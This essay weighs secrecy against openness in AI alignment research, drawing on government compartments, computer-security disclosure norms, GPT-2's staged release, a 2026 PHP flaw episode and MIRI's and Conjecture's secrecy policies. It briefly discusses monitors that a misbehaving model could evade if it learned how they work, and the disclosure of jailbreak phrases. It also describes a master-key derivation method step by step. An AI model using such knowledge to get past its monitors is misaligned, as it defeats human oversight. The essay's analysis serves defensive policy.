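Suppose an organisation has 300 people, and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking a secret they know in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody leaks is 0.998^300, or about 55%, so a secret everyone knows has about a 45% chance of leaking that year. If only 20 people know it, the chance is about 3.9%.

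If the organisation vets everyone and this halves each person's risk, the probability that a secret known to all 300 leaks falls from 45% to 26%. That is a useful reduction, but telling only 20 people and vetting none of them would lower the probability far more, and the organisation would have no sensitive vetting files to lose.

Vetting can also exclude a lot of honest people, because leakers are rare. With these numbers, an average of 0.6 people out of 300 leak each year. Suppose a background check catches half of them and wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. It would turn away about 30 honest people and 0.3 leakers, or 100 honest people for each leaker. A large government can probably find replacements, but a small research field would struggle to.

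Restricting access to research also makes serious errors in it less likely to be found. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 64% with 20 readers and almost 100% with 300.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of a leak if vetting halves the risk | Chance that someone finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
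| 20 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 64% |
| 45 | 8.6% | 4.4% | 90% |
| 100 | 18% | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 45% | 26% | Almost 100% |

Most of the benefit of review comes from the first few dozen readers. Going from 45 readers to 300 raises the chance of finding the error by less than 10 percentage points, but the chance of a leak by more than 36. If the work contains an error, and missing it would be as harmful as a leak, expected harm is lowest with about 66 readers and no vetting. If a leak would be ten times as harmful, the best number is about 19. So a group of 20 makes sense for a secret whose leak would be disastrous, but is too small for a safety method whose failure would be as bad as its disclosure.

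All of this assumes that people leak, and notice errors, independently, which is probably false. If the same fraudulent email would fool either everybody or nobody, the risk of a leak is much the same whether 20 people know the secret or 300. More generally, when leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the calculation suggests.

The risk of someone breaking into the network and copying the files doesn't depend on how many employees have read them. If there is a 5% chance of such a theft each year, on top of the risk from individuals, the chance of losing the secret is 8.7% with 20 readers and 48% with 300. The smaller group is still much safer, but the added risk of theft more than doubles its total risk, while barely changing that of the larger group. A group that limits its secrets to a few people but keeps them on a badly protected server therefore wastes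 much of its effort.

Independence matters even more for finding errors, because readers with the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same things. Suppose nobody in the organisation can see 30% of serious errors, and each reader has about a 7% chance of noticing any of the others, which keeps the average at 5%. Twenty readers would then find an error 54% of the time, and 300 readers would find it about 70% of the time. Adding more of the same people could not raise that figure above 70%, but one outsider who thinks differently might find some of the remaining 30%.

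The readers in a small group may also be better than average at spotting errors, because the people who need to know about a piece of work are often those who understand it best. If each of the 20 had a 15% chance of spotting the error, the group would find it 96% of the time. That weakens the case for telling everyone, though a need-to-know rule selects people for their tasks, not their willingness to disagree. An organisation that wants criticism from a small group would have to make criticism someone's task, which would give that person a need to know.

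### What the system asks of a researcher

A researcher who joins this kind of organisation may have to leave work unpublished, limit what they discuss with colleagues, undergo background checks and accept restrictions based on nationality. Much security research is public and has none of these requirements. Some of the requirements conflict with an academic career much more than others.

Leaving work unpublished is the most serious conflict, because universities hire and promote people largely for what they publish. A professor can still hold a clearance for one project and publish on others, since officials cannot classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. People who have signed certain nondisclosure agreements must submit their writing for official review before they publish it, which delays the paper but still lets them publish. The problem is worst for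 young researchers whose best work is all secret, because later employers can't read it, and neither can the colleagues who would normally write references.

Limits on discussion are hard to fit into a university. A researcher with a secret result can't present it at a seminar or ask a friend in another department whether the proof looks right. Supervising students is harder still, because a student needs a thesis that examiners can read. In a company or government laboratory, the same researcher could at least talk to the others in the compartment.

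Background checks are intrusive, but they don't prevent anyone from publishing. An academic with a simple life and few foreign ties might find them merely tedious. They do more to deter people with many foreign collaborators, recent drug use or a history of unauthorised hacking. Some very good candidates for alignment and security work are probably in that group.

With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get access to US classified information. Naturalised citizens qualify, and under the government-wide guidelines dual citizenship is not disqualifying in itself. Under the 1995 order, an agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign expert limited access for a specific project. The agency must be able to release the information to the expert's own country, and investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the expert's life. A university group with students from several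 countries could not bring them all into a classified project, so the professor would have to leave some out or keep the project away from the group. Private organisations don't have to copy the citizenship rule. An alignment group with staff in London and Berkeley would have a strong reason not to, since it would have to exclude many of its own researchers without any evidence against them.

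## Open disclosure within computer security

Many security experts have never held a clearance. They look for flaws in software that anyone can download, explain their findings in blog posts and conference talks, and get jobs partly because employers have seen this work. A research field that puts nearly everything online would seem fairly normal to them. But security researchers have also argued for decades about when to publish dangerous findings, and they have customs for publishing them.

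### Keep the key secret, not the design

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers, including that the system could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

An army that loses a key can choose another one the same day. If its safety depended on keeping the cipher's design secret, a leak would force it to invent a new cipher and retrain everyone who used it. Publishing the design also lets strangers test it. Almost anyone can devise a cipher that they can't break themselves, so useful evidence of security comes from many capable people trying to break it and failing. Security experts use "security through obscurity" as a pejorative term for relying on attackers' ignorance.

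The principle limits what a defender may rely on, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a design, and some organisations keep theirs private as an extra obstacle. It also applies to security mechanisms rather than the assets they protect, so it gives an AI company no reason to publish its model weights. The company could follow the principle by making sure that the weights would be safe even from a thief with a full plan of the company's network. In alignment research, the principle applies more directly to monitoring. A cryptographer would not call a monitor secure if it catches a misbehaving model only while the model lacks information about how the monitor works.

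### Full and coordinated disclosure

A flaw in software that people already use is harder to handle, because a published description helps attackers until somebody fixes the flaw. Some researchers practise full disclosure, publishing all the details immediately, sometimes with an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in). They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users who hear of it can at least switch off the affected feature, and that companies tend to ignore private reports if ignoring them has no consequences.

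Other researchers publish the flaw but not the exploit. In 2004 Stefan Esser announced a flaw in PHP, a programming language that now runs about 70% of websites, on the public mailing list Bugtraq. According to *php2shell*, an account by the security firm Calif, Esser thought the flaw too serious to release an exploit for it. Keeping his exploit private probably delayed amateurs, but two commercial exploit developers later wrote their own, which they also kept private.

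The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which AI researchers have often called by its older name, "responsible disclosure". It goes roughly like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers check it. In Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, a member of PHP's team explains that nobody gives a verdict until one of them has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem.
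3. The maintainers write a fix and test it, often with the finder's help.
4. If many organisations will have to act at once, the maintainers tell some of them early, under an embargo. This is an agreed period during which only those preparing the fix know about the flaw.
5. On the agreed date, the maintainers publish the fix and a public warning together.
6. The finder publishes a full technical account and takes the credit.

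People who find a flaw usually set a deadline for disclosing it publicly, so that maintainers can't use the embargo to keep it hidden indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

An embargo resembles a need-to-know compartment with an end date, but people join it because they can help, usually without a background check. It also burdens researchers much less than permanent secrecy does, because they can still publish after a delay of a few weeks.

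### Who gains from publication

Coordinated disclosure makes sense only if publication eventually helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this happens by comparing what each side gains from a piece of research.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. They also gain little if they can't use what it says, perhaps because they don't read research or because the paper leaves out too much. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

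Who benefits from a disclosure depends on what the researcher releases. A ready-made exploit lets people with almost no skill carry out an attack. A deep scientific insight helps even expert engineers if they would never have thought of it themselves. Model weights mostly help people who could not have afforded to train the model.

How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how easily it spreads. A warning about an obvious danger tells them nothing new. Some defensive knowledge is also useful to attackers. For example, a published detector shows them what to avoid.

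Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for a conference or funder that can set a rule, but a lone researcher who can't bind anyone else may withhold work without protecting anyone.

The framework covers deliberate misuse but not the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

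### A software flaw, a pathogen and a master key

By this test, there is a reasonable case for publishing an ordinary software flaw once the maintainers have had time to write a fix. Programmers can often write one within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because new flaws appear constantly and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

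Research on how to make a dangerous virus is different because there may be no fix. Nobody has produced a vaccine for HIV, for example. If defenders can't develop a vaccine or treatment, telling them how to make the virus does little to protect anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that publication might be better if an effective treatment could be developed reasonably soon.

The attack on master keys shows that a fix can exist and still be nearly useless. Many apartment blocks and offices have locks that open with either the tenant's own key or a master key. At each position along the key, the lock accepts two depths of cut, one for the tenant's key and one for the master key. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how a tenant could work out the master key.

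The tenant copies their own key but changes the depth at one position until the copy opens the lock. The new depth is the master key's depth at that position. If no other depth works, the tenant's key and the master key are the same there. The tenant repeats this at every other position. With six positions and seven possible depths, this takes at most 6 × 6 = 36 tries, whereas there are 7^6 = 117,649 possible keys. The tenant needs only a file, some blank keys and a door they are allowed to open.

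Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Somebody would have to change the locks in every building, at considerable expense, and most owners would presumably not bother. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Owners did learn from the publication that their locks were weaker than they had thought, so those with something valuable to protect could replace them. But Blaze had applied the habits of computer security, where fixes are cheap, to locks, which are expensive to replace.

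### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. It published a paper and the weights of the smallest version, but withheld the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and released bigger versions in May and August. In November it released the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

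When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" and the practice of delaying publication from computer security, where the delay gives developers time to write a patch. The months between GPT-2 releases gave researchers time to study the smaller models and work on ways to detect machine-written text, but nobody was developing a fix that would make the largest model safe to release.

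OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study the threat. The team published the code, gave the larger model weights to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. It reasoned that attackers could easily build their own model, that defenders need to understand an attack to stop it, and that security through obscurity doesn't work.

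Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, used two nearly opposite views of the risk to support openness. He first criticised OpenAI for delaying release, arguing that such language models were not dangerous. When his own team released a language model immediately, he argued that the models were dangerous and that researchers should therefore have access to them, as in information security.

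Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made and published their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same, and that OpenAI therefore gained nothing by withholding the weights. Their project is good evidence that capable people with access to computing power could copy the model. But most potential misusers could not have done this, and the students gave them the weights anyway.

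Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that a software embargo often lasts only about a month, far less than OpenAI's delay. Project Zero's 90 days suggests that some last longer. But the length depends mainly on how long the fix takes, and OpenAI had no comparable fix to wait for.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy is weak mainly because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Telling the public to be more suspicious of what they read also has a drawback, since people may stop believing true things.

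Automatic detection would only partly help. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on them. To catch faked voices, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

What attackers and defenders already know also makes publication riskier. Few groups outside AI research could have come up with the ideas themselves, so a paper may help attackers a lot. Some likely defenders, such as Facebook, employ many AI researchers and might have made the discovery without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security.

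The GPT-2 release can't show whether they are right. OpenAI found little misuse, which could mean that the model was fairly harmless or that fake reviews are hard to trace to a particular model.

Their argument also fits some alignment research better than others. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. If the chatbot runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix it for everyone at once, much as a website owner fixes a software flaw. But if people have downloaded the weights, the old copies remain in use, and the case is closer to that of the master key. The same discovery could therefore call for a short embargo with one model and a much longer silence with another.

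### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Vulnerabilities in PHP were a much larger test of coordinated disclosure in 2026, when AI models could find flaws and write exploits quickly. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some data half-built and later treat it as finished. An attacker who triggered this could run their own code on the server without logging in. A related flaw let a later request use memory that PHP had already freed.

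A PHP developer noticed the first signs of a security flaw in 2024, while fixing another problem from an outside audit, but nobody could find a way to exploit it. PHP's security team had several possible fixes, each of which might break something, and work kept stopping and starting because the team decided by consensus. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure" and attributes it to the team's decision-making and lack of resources. An advocate of full disclosure could fairly reply that a public deadline would have forced the team to choose a fix.

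On 11 August 2026 Calif reported a working attack found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Calif and OpenAI were not wholly independent, because Calif was using OpenAI's model in an OpenAI programme, but OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* states that Wiz discovered both flaws independently. After two years in which nobody had found an attack, several teams found one within two weeks. Attackers with similar tools could probably do the same.

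The maintainers kept the secret for about ten weeks while they worked on a fix that changed 390 files. By the end, close to 100 vendors were preparing for the release. Even if each had only a 1% chance of leaking the secret, independent of the others, the probability of at least one leak would be about 63%.

The leaks came on Tuesday 20 October, two days before the planned release. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives a timeline that includes an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of Calif's exploit tool and a short video of an attack. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward by a day.

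Some of this was carelessness rather than defiance. In *PHP2Shell*, Pearlman (2026) says that Calif published the video by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who spread the news had not known of any restrictions. Embargoed news can easily reach people who never agreed to the embargo.

Chainguard, which supplies ready-made builds of open-source software, deliberately broke the embargo by publishing fixed versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, just over six hours before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said it did so because the flaw was easy to find, a lot was already public, and other vendors had confirmed that attackers were using it. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that the vendors had seen only unsuccessful attempts.

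Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann and points out that if probing were enough to end an embargo, none could survive, because somebody is always probing. That answers only one of Lorenc's reasons, and his stronger one is how Chainguard learned of the flaw. On the Friday before the release, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt.

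Lorenc was defending his own decision, but if his account is right, a hint was nearly as useful as the details. An embargo would then have to hide the flaw's existence as well as its description, which is very difficult when 100 vendors are visibly preparing for something. Early release is still a poor remedy. Chainguard let anyone use its builds, but most PHP users get their software elsewhere, and attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs.

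Reports differ on attacks before the fix was released. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the public leaks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, several hours after the leaks began. OffSeq was watching decoy servers that nobody could break into, so it could count attempts but not successes. The PHP team had identified no working exploit in attackers' hands when it released the fix. The reports may disagree partly because people use "exploitation" for failed attempts as well as break-ins.

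The leak was also less useful to defenders, who needed exact instructions, than to attackers, who needed only a clue about where to look. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about what to do. Website owners were repeating advice to switch off one setting, which helped only against the less prominent flaw. None of the articles Daubois read included the official notice's first recommendation for the more prominent one.

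Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. By the end of the month, though, the expected wave of mass break-ins had not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the embargo, which gave the biggest web hosts fixes before the public got them, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because few break-ins would have followed either a successful embargo or a false alarm.

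The secrecy may have made the fix worse. In November PHP had to correct an incomplete repair of the October flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). A small group had rewritten some of the most delicate parts of PHP under pressure, and most of the programmers who might have spotted a mistake could not see the work until it was public.

Publishing a flaw before a fix is available also has drawbacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, describes another flaw that became public two days after the October release. PHP was still preparing the fix almost four weeks later, and anyone could read about the flaw in the meantime.

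*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI has since proposed for handling flaws that AI finds. Maintainers would decide who learns of a flaw first, which would make it clearer who is in charge of an embargo. An outsider with a good model could still find the flaw independently, so writing and installing fixes faster is probably the more dependable improvement.

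### What needs secrecy, and for how long

Passwords and cryptographic keys need to stay secret for as long as anyone uses them. Keeping them secret has no downside, because strangers can't improve a password by inspecting it. An unfixed flaw needs to stay secret for a few weeks or months, after which website owners need to know as much as possible about it.

The details of one organisation's defences are usually worth hiding for longer. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who points out that an army learns little from outsiders by publishing the location of its land mines, whereas open-source programmers learn a lot by letting strangers read their code. An AI company's list of its alarms and who can switch them off is more like the location of the land mines than like open-source code.

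Knowledge is hardest to handle when it mainly helps attackers and no fix exists, because there is no obvious date to release it. Examples include a recipe for an untreatable virus and possibly the weights of a model that could help someone make such a virus. Coordinated disclosure offers little guidance in these cases, and need-to-know rules fit them better.

Publication improves cipher designs, methods for finding flaws and most defensive tools, because more people test them. Publishing accounts of failure is also useful. Other open-source projects can learn from the PHP Foundation's description of how its team stalled, and an attacker gains very little from it now that the fix is out.

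People also learn the field from published research. In Calif's account, the author describes following Esser's PHP research as a child, when Esser was publishing flaws and keeping the worst exploit private. Twenty-two years after Esser's warning about memory limits, Calif found a new way to attack the same part of PHP. This is one firm's story, but it suggests a field can publish most of its work and still produce deep expertise. Public research is probably less useful for learning to catch a spy among the staff, because people who do that work publish much less.

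An alignment group could therefore hire an excellent security researcher who is used to publishing nearly everything after a short wait to find flaws in its software and test its monitoring. But it would also need someone used to keeping secrets indefinitely to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

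## Secrecy that alignment researchers adopted themselves

Some alignment groups have kept much of their research secret because they worried that AI researchers acting in good faith would use a good alignment idea to build powerful systems sooner. They rarely mentioned spies as a reason.

### Information hazards and theft

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of worry in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone else cause it.

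Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a capable person can work out the details. For example, knowing that somebody has built a nuclear bomb makes it more likely that others will succeed. Even published facts can become more dangerous when someone points out which of them matter, because an adversary who hears experts discuss their worst fears can skip most of the search for ways to do harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy can have the same effect, because people assume that whatever someone is hiding must be valuable.

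Bostrom's "development hazard" is the risk that progress in a field will give people harmful new abilities, whether or not anyone in particular is an enemy. His "enemy hazard" is the risk that information will strengthen an enemy, perhaps through spying, so theft is one way hazardous information can spread. Preventing theft is a separate problem from judging what would happen if people learned something, because it depends on who wants the information and how hard they would try to get it.

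Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of the distinction because it came out of alignment research and also made language models much more useful. Publishing it gave every AI developer a better training method, and better server security would not have prevented that. If the inventors had kept it secret but stored it on a poorly protected laptop, they would have contained the information hazard only until someone tried to steal it.

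A group that starts withholding research because of information hazards may need better security than it did when it published everything, because its unpublished ideas are now worth stealing.

### What Yudkowsky asked for in 2017

In November 2017 Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Two of the six requirements in the reply concern secrecy.

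"Research closure" is a project's ability to keep ideas and code within a trusted part of the project. In the weakest version, staff can decline to publish a discovery, though this puts them at some disadvantage and colleagues grumble that someone else will publish it within six months anyway. In a better project, some of the staff form a closed group with the leaders' support. In an adequate one, everybody agrees with the secrecy, and information goes only to people who need it.

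The other is operational security, or "opsec". At the lowest level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the next level, "Your little brother cannot steal the IP." At an adequate project, a major government could not secretly take the code without an unusual effort. All members would be screened as if for a government security clearance, and the AGI would run in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks.

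Yudkowsky set the standard this high because he expected the leading project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely, but that anyone with the code could make extremely dangerous by removing the safeguards. He thought leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, because they might let a rival build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. Someone who expects several companies to reach AGI at about the same time would have less reason to want such a high standard, because a leak from one of them would change less.

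Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, was thinking about foreign spies in 2017, and the document mentions Russian intelligence agencies by name. He also wanted security experts to work on alignment itself. The document advises anyone starting a project without the right people to talk to a brilliant computer security researcher before talking to a brilliant machine learning researcher. Yudkowsky thought this might fail but wanted to see someone try it.

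Hardly any security researchers could have read this invitation, because MIRI did not publish the document until May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in the comments on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post (2022) that staff had wanted to release it for years but never managed a revision they liked. However, in 2017 MIRI shared a strategy summary that listed strong opsec and research closure among the things a good project would need, and promised more detail later.

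### MIRI stops publishing by default

In 2018 MIRI adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained the policy in a post that several colleagues helped write.

MIRI had been cautious before. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a board member, recalling that its researchers had "paranoidly" checked that logical induction was not dangerous before they released it. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, had no practical engineering use.

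The new research was about what Soares calls "deconfusion", which means understanding a subject well enough to stop talking nonsense about it. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks, and hoped to find methods that people could understand and align more easily.

Soares feared that such research might also help people build more capable AI, and used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should tell everyone about discoveries of this kind. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, so publishing a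 discovery like it might do harm years later. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, so it preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

It also hoped that secrecy would help its researchers think. Those who expected to publish tended to flinch from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. Researchers said they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own reports, including Soares's, so it is hard to know how much secrecy improved their ideas.

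MIRI also wanted to move quickly, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders and worrying about how they will look both take time. Soares compared the policy to the "stealth mode" of some start-up companies, though better focus was not a major consideration on its own.

Soares also did not think that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's rambling notebooks on electricity, which physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Few machine learning researchers had any use for logical induction, and many people who read MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had written them.

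Soares therefore thought the research was too confused to help other people and possibly too dangerous to show them. These views are consistent if an idea is useless now but becomes dangerous in ten years, after others have developed it. But that possibility makes the policy hard to test, because a lack of outside interest in MIRI's work would not show that the work was safe.

In the post, Soares said he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, and expected MIRI to experience most of them in full. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and judge their ability. It would get less criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and could not help them as much in return. Donors would have less information for judging MIRI. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social friction.

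Soares doesn't mention thieves, spies or hackers in this explanation, or protections such as encryption and background checks. MIRI may have had such protections and sensibly kept quiet about them, but all the reasons it gave would apply just as well if there were no spies. In Yudkowsky's terms, MIRI announced research closure without mentioning opsec.

In 2022, Bensinger wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. Bensinger added that some of MIRI's research was still producing results, but too slowly for leaders who expected AGI soon. By then they wanted to share more of their thinking, which is partly why the 2017 document came out. In 2024, MIRI made policy and communications its top focus. It explained in its newsletter that it had become more pessimistic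 about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development. It continued to support some technical research.

The failure of MIRI's unpublished research is weak evidence against secrecy, since most attempts to rebuild a subject from its foundations would also fail if done openly. But secrecy makes the failure less useful to others, because a researcher who wants to replace gradient descent can't learn from the unpublished work which approaches MIRI tried or why they didn't work.

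### May colleagues ask what you are working on?

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), former researcher Jessica Taylor objected to how MIRI kept secrets from its own staff. She worked there from 2015 to 2017, so the rules she describes came before the public announcement. Much of the post concerns mental health in and around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked organisation.

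By Taylor's account, MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to admit it. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that an open discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner.

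One commenter replied that rules like this are normal in military and intelligence work, where people can't discuss some projects even within their own small group and can't admit that others exist. Taylor answered that the rule at MIRI hid only who was working on something secret, and that nobody could deduce an AI technique from that. Taylor thought researchers should be free to say that they had a secret project without saying what it was.

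The commenter was right that the rule was not bizarre. Another commenter added that even reliable people make mistakes, and compartments limit the damage. But MIRI seems to have copied only one part of the government's system. Taylor describes nothing like the government's written limits on secrecy or its employees' right to challenge a classification. The fact that the rule is normal elsewhere also does not show that it helped MIRI.

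Taylor's alternative looks better for a small research institute, although Taylor overstated the case by calling it better in every way. A spy could use a list of people with secret projects to decide whose laptop to attack. Where everybody knows everybody's speciality, the list might also reveal what the projects are about. These are good reasons to hide who has secret projects if someone is trying to steal the research. If the main fear is that ideas will spread through ordinary conversation, researchers can prevent that by not describing them, and there is little point in also hiding who has them. Hiding the names could do considerable harm, because two people stuck on the same problem would meet only if an executive noticed the connection.

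Taylor inferred that such a poor rule must have had another motive, such as keeping researchers isolated and under control. That does not follow, because people with little experience of secrecy could easily write a clumsy rule by accident. Someone who had managed compartments professionally might have talked them out of it. A commenter who had spent six years at the two organisations also reported a very different experience, without calling Taylor's account false.

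### Conjecture writes the rules down

The alignment company Conjecture later published its internal policy on information hazards, leaving out only the details of its computer security. The policy covers information that could speed up progress towards AGI, but not information that would merely embarrass the company.

Conjecture justified its secrecy policy with a calculation like the one used to justify government compartments. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture therefore assigned every project to one of three levels of secrecy.

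| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to move it down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the company's coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, since it is already public |

Conjecture's policy makes it much easier to make something secret than to release it. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator, Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, has to justify a refusal. Under US classification rules, information stays unclassified in cases of doubt, and anything classified must have a release date. Conjecture's policy sets no such dates. A cautious company with these rules would probably accumulate secrets that no longer mattered.

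The policy also reflects Bostrom's point about attention. Conjecture wanted to keep secret even its use of a published technique to train its models faster, because other developers might take the technique more seriously if they knew.

Several of these rules would be familiar to a security officer. Staff share a secret only with those who need to know it, sign nondisclosure agreements and lose their jobs if they leak on purpose. But Conjecture stated that it had designed the policy to stop leaks, especially accidental ones, "rather than being spy-resistant", and promised other policies to deal with spies. Some of its choices make more sense against accidents than against spies. Leahy, for example, has access to every secret and private project, which helps to settle arguments about what people may share but gives a spy a single person to target. Staff are supposed to share secrets aloud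 where possible so that fewer copies exist, but this would also leave an investigator with fewer records after a leak.

Conjecture came close to Taylor's answer on the question that divided Taylor and MIRI. It allowed employees to tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret, though it preferred that they not bring it up.

Conjecture also gave more attention to how secrecy affects people than MIRI's 2018 post does. Its employees were mostly young immigrants who socialized largely with their colleagues and mainly talked about work. Someone who can't talk about their work may become lonely or stressed, and so more likely to confide in the wrong person. The company considered, but did not promise, giving people some public work alongside a secret project, or adding a trusted friend to the group who would know only the outline. It also told staff not to brag to romantic partners,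 and warned them that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history.

### A year inside a private project

Thomas Kwa's experience at MIRI shows how secrecy can affect the research itself. In September 2022, Kwa joined a small team that Soares mentored part-time. The team was trying to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking, and Kwa was underwhelmed by what it produced. Kwa described the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a written LessWrong conversation with the users Raemon and Bird Concept and several teammates.

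The team had a single compartment, which Kwa calls an "info bubble". Members could share their own ideas with outsiders but needed approval to share Soares's. The rule was hard to apply because the purpose of the project was to learn to think like Soares. Before sharing an idea, members had to work out which earlier ideas it came from and whose those were, which discouraged them from sharing anything.

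Soares later commented that the agreement had left such decisions to Vivek Hebbar, one of the team, and that the others may not have understood this. If so, about six people spent much of a year under a stricter rule than their mentor intended. A written policy like Conjecture's might have prevented the confusion.

Soares also kept most of his detailed theories from the team, because they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. He thought sufficiently talented researchers could do good work without the theories, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa suspects the project would have gone better with full access.

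The fear was that Soares's way of thinking would spread from the team to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI. Kwa later estimated, very roughly, a 15% chance that this way of thinking would help people build more capable AI. If it would, Kwa put the chance of its spreading at 15% even if the team was careful, and 50% if members talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives about a 2% chance of harm with care and 7.5% without it, so being careful lowered the risk by about five percentage points. Kwa had earlier been more confident in the team's methods and would have put the chance that they were useful at 45%, in which case being careful lowered the risk by about 16 points.

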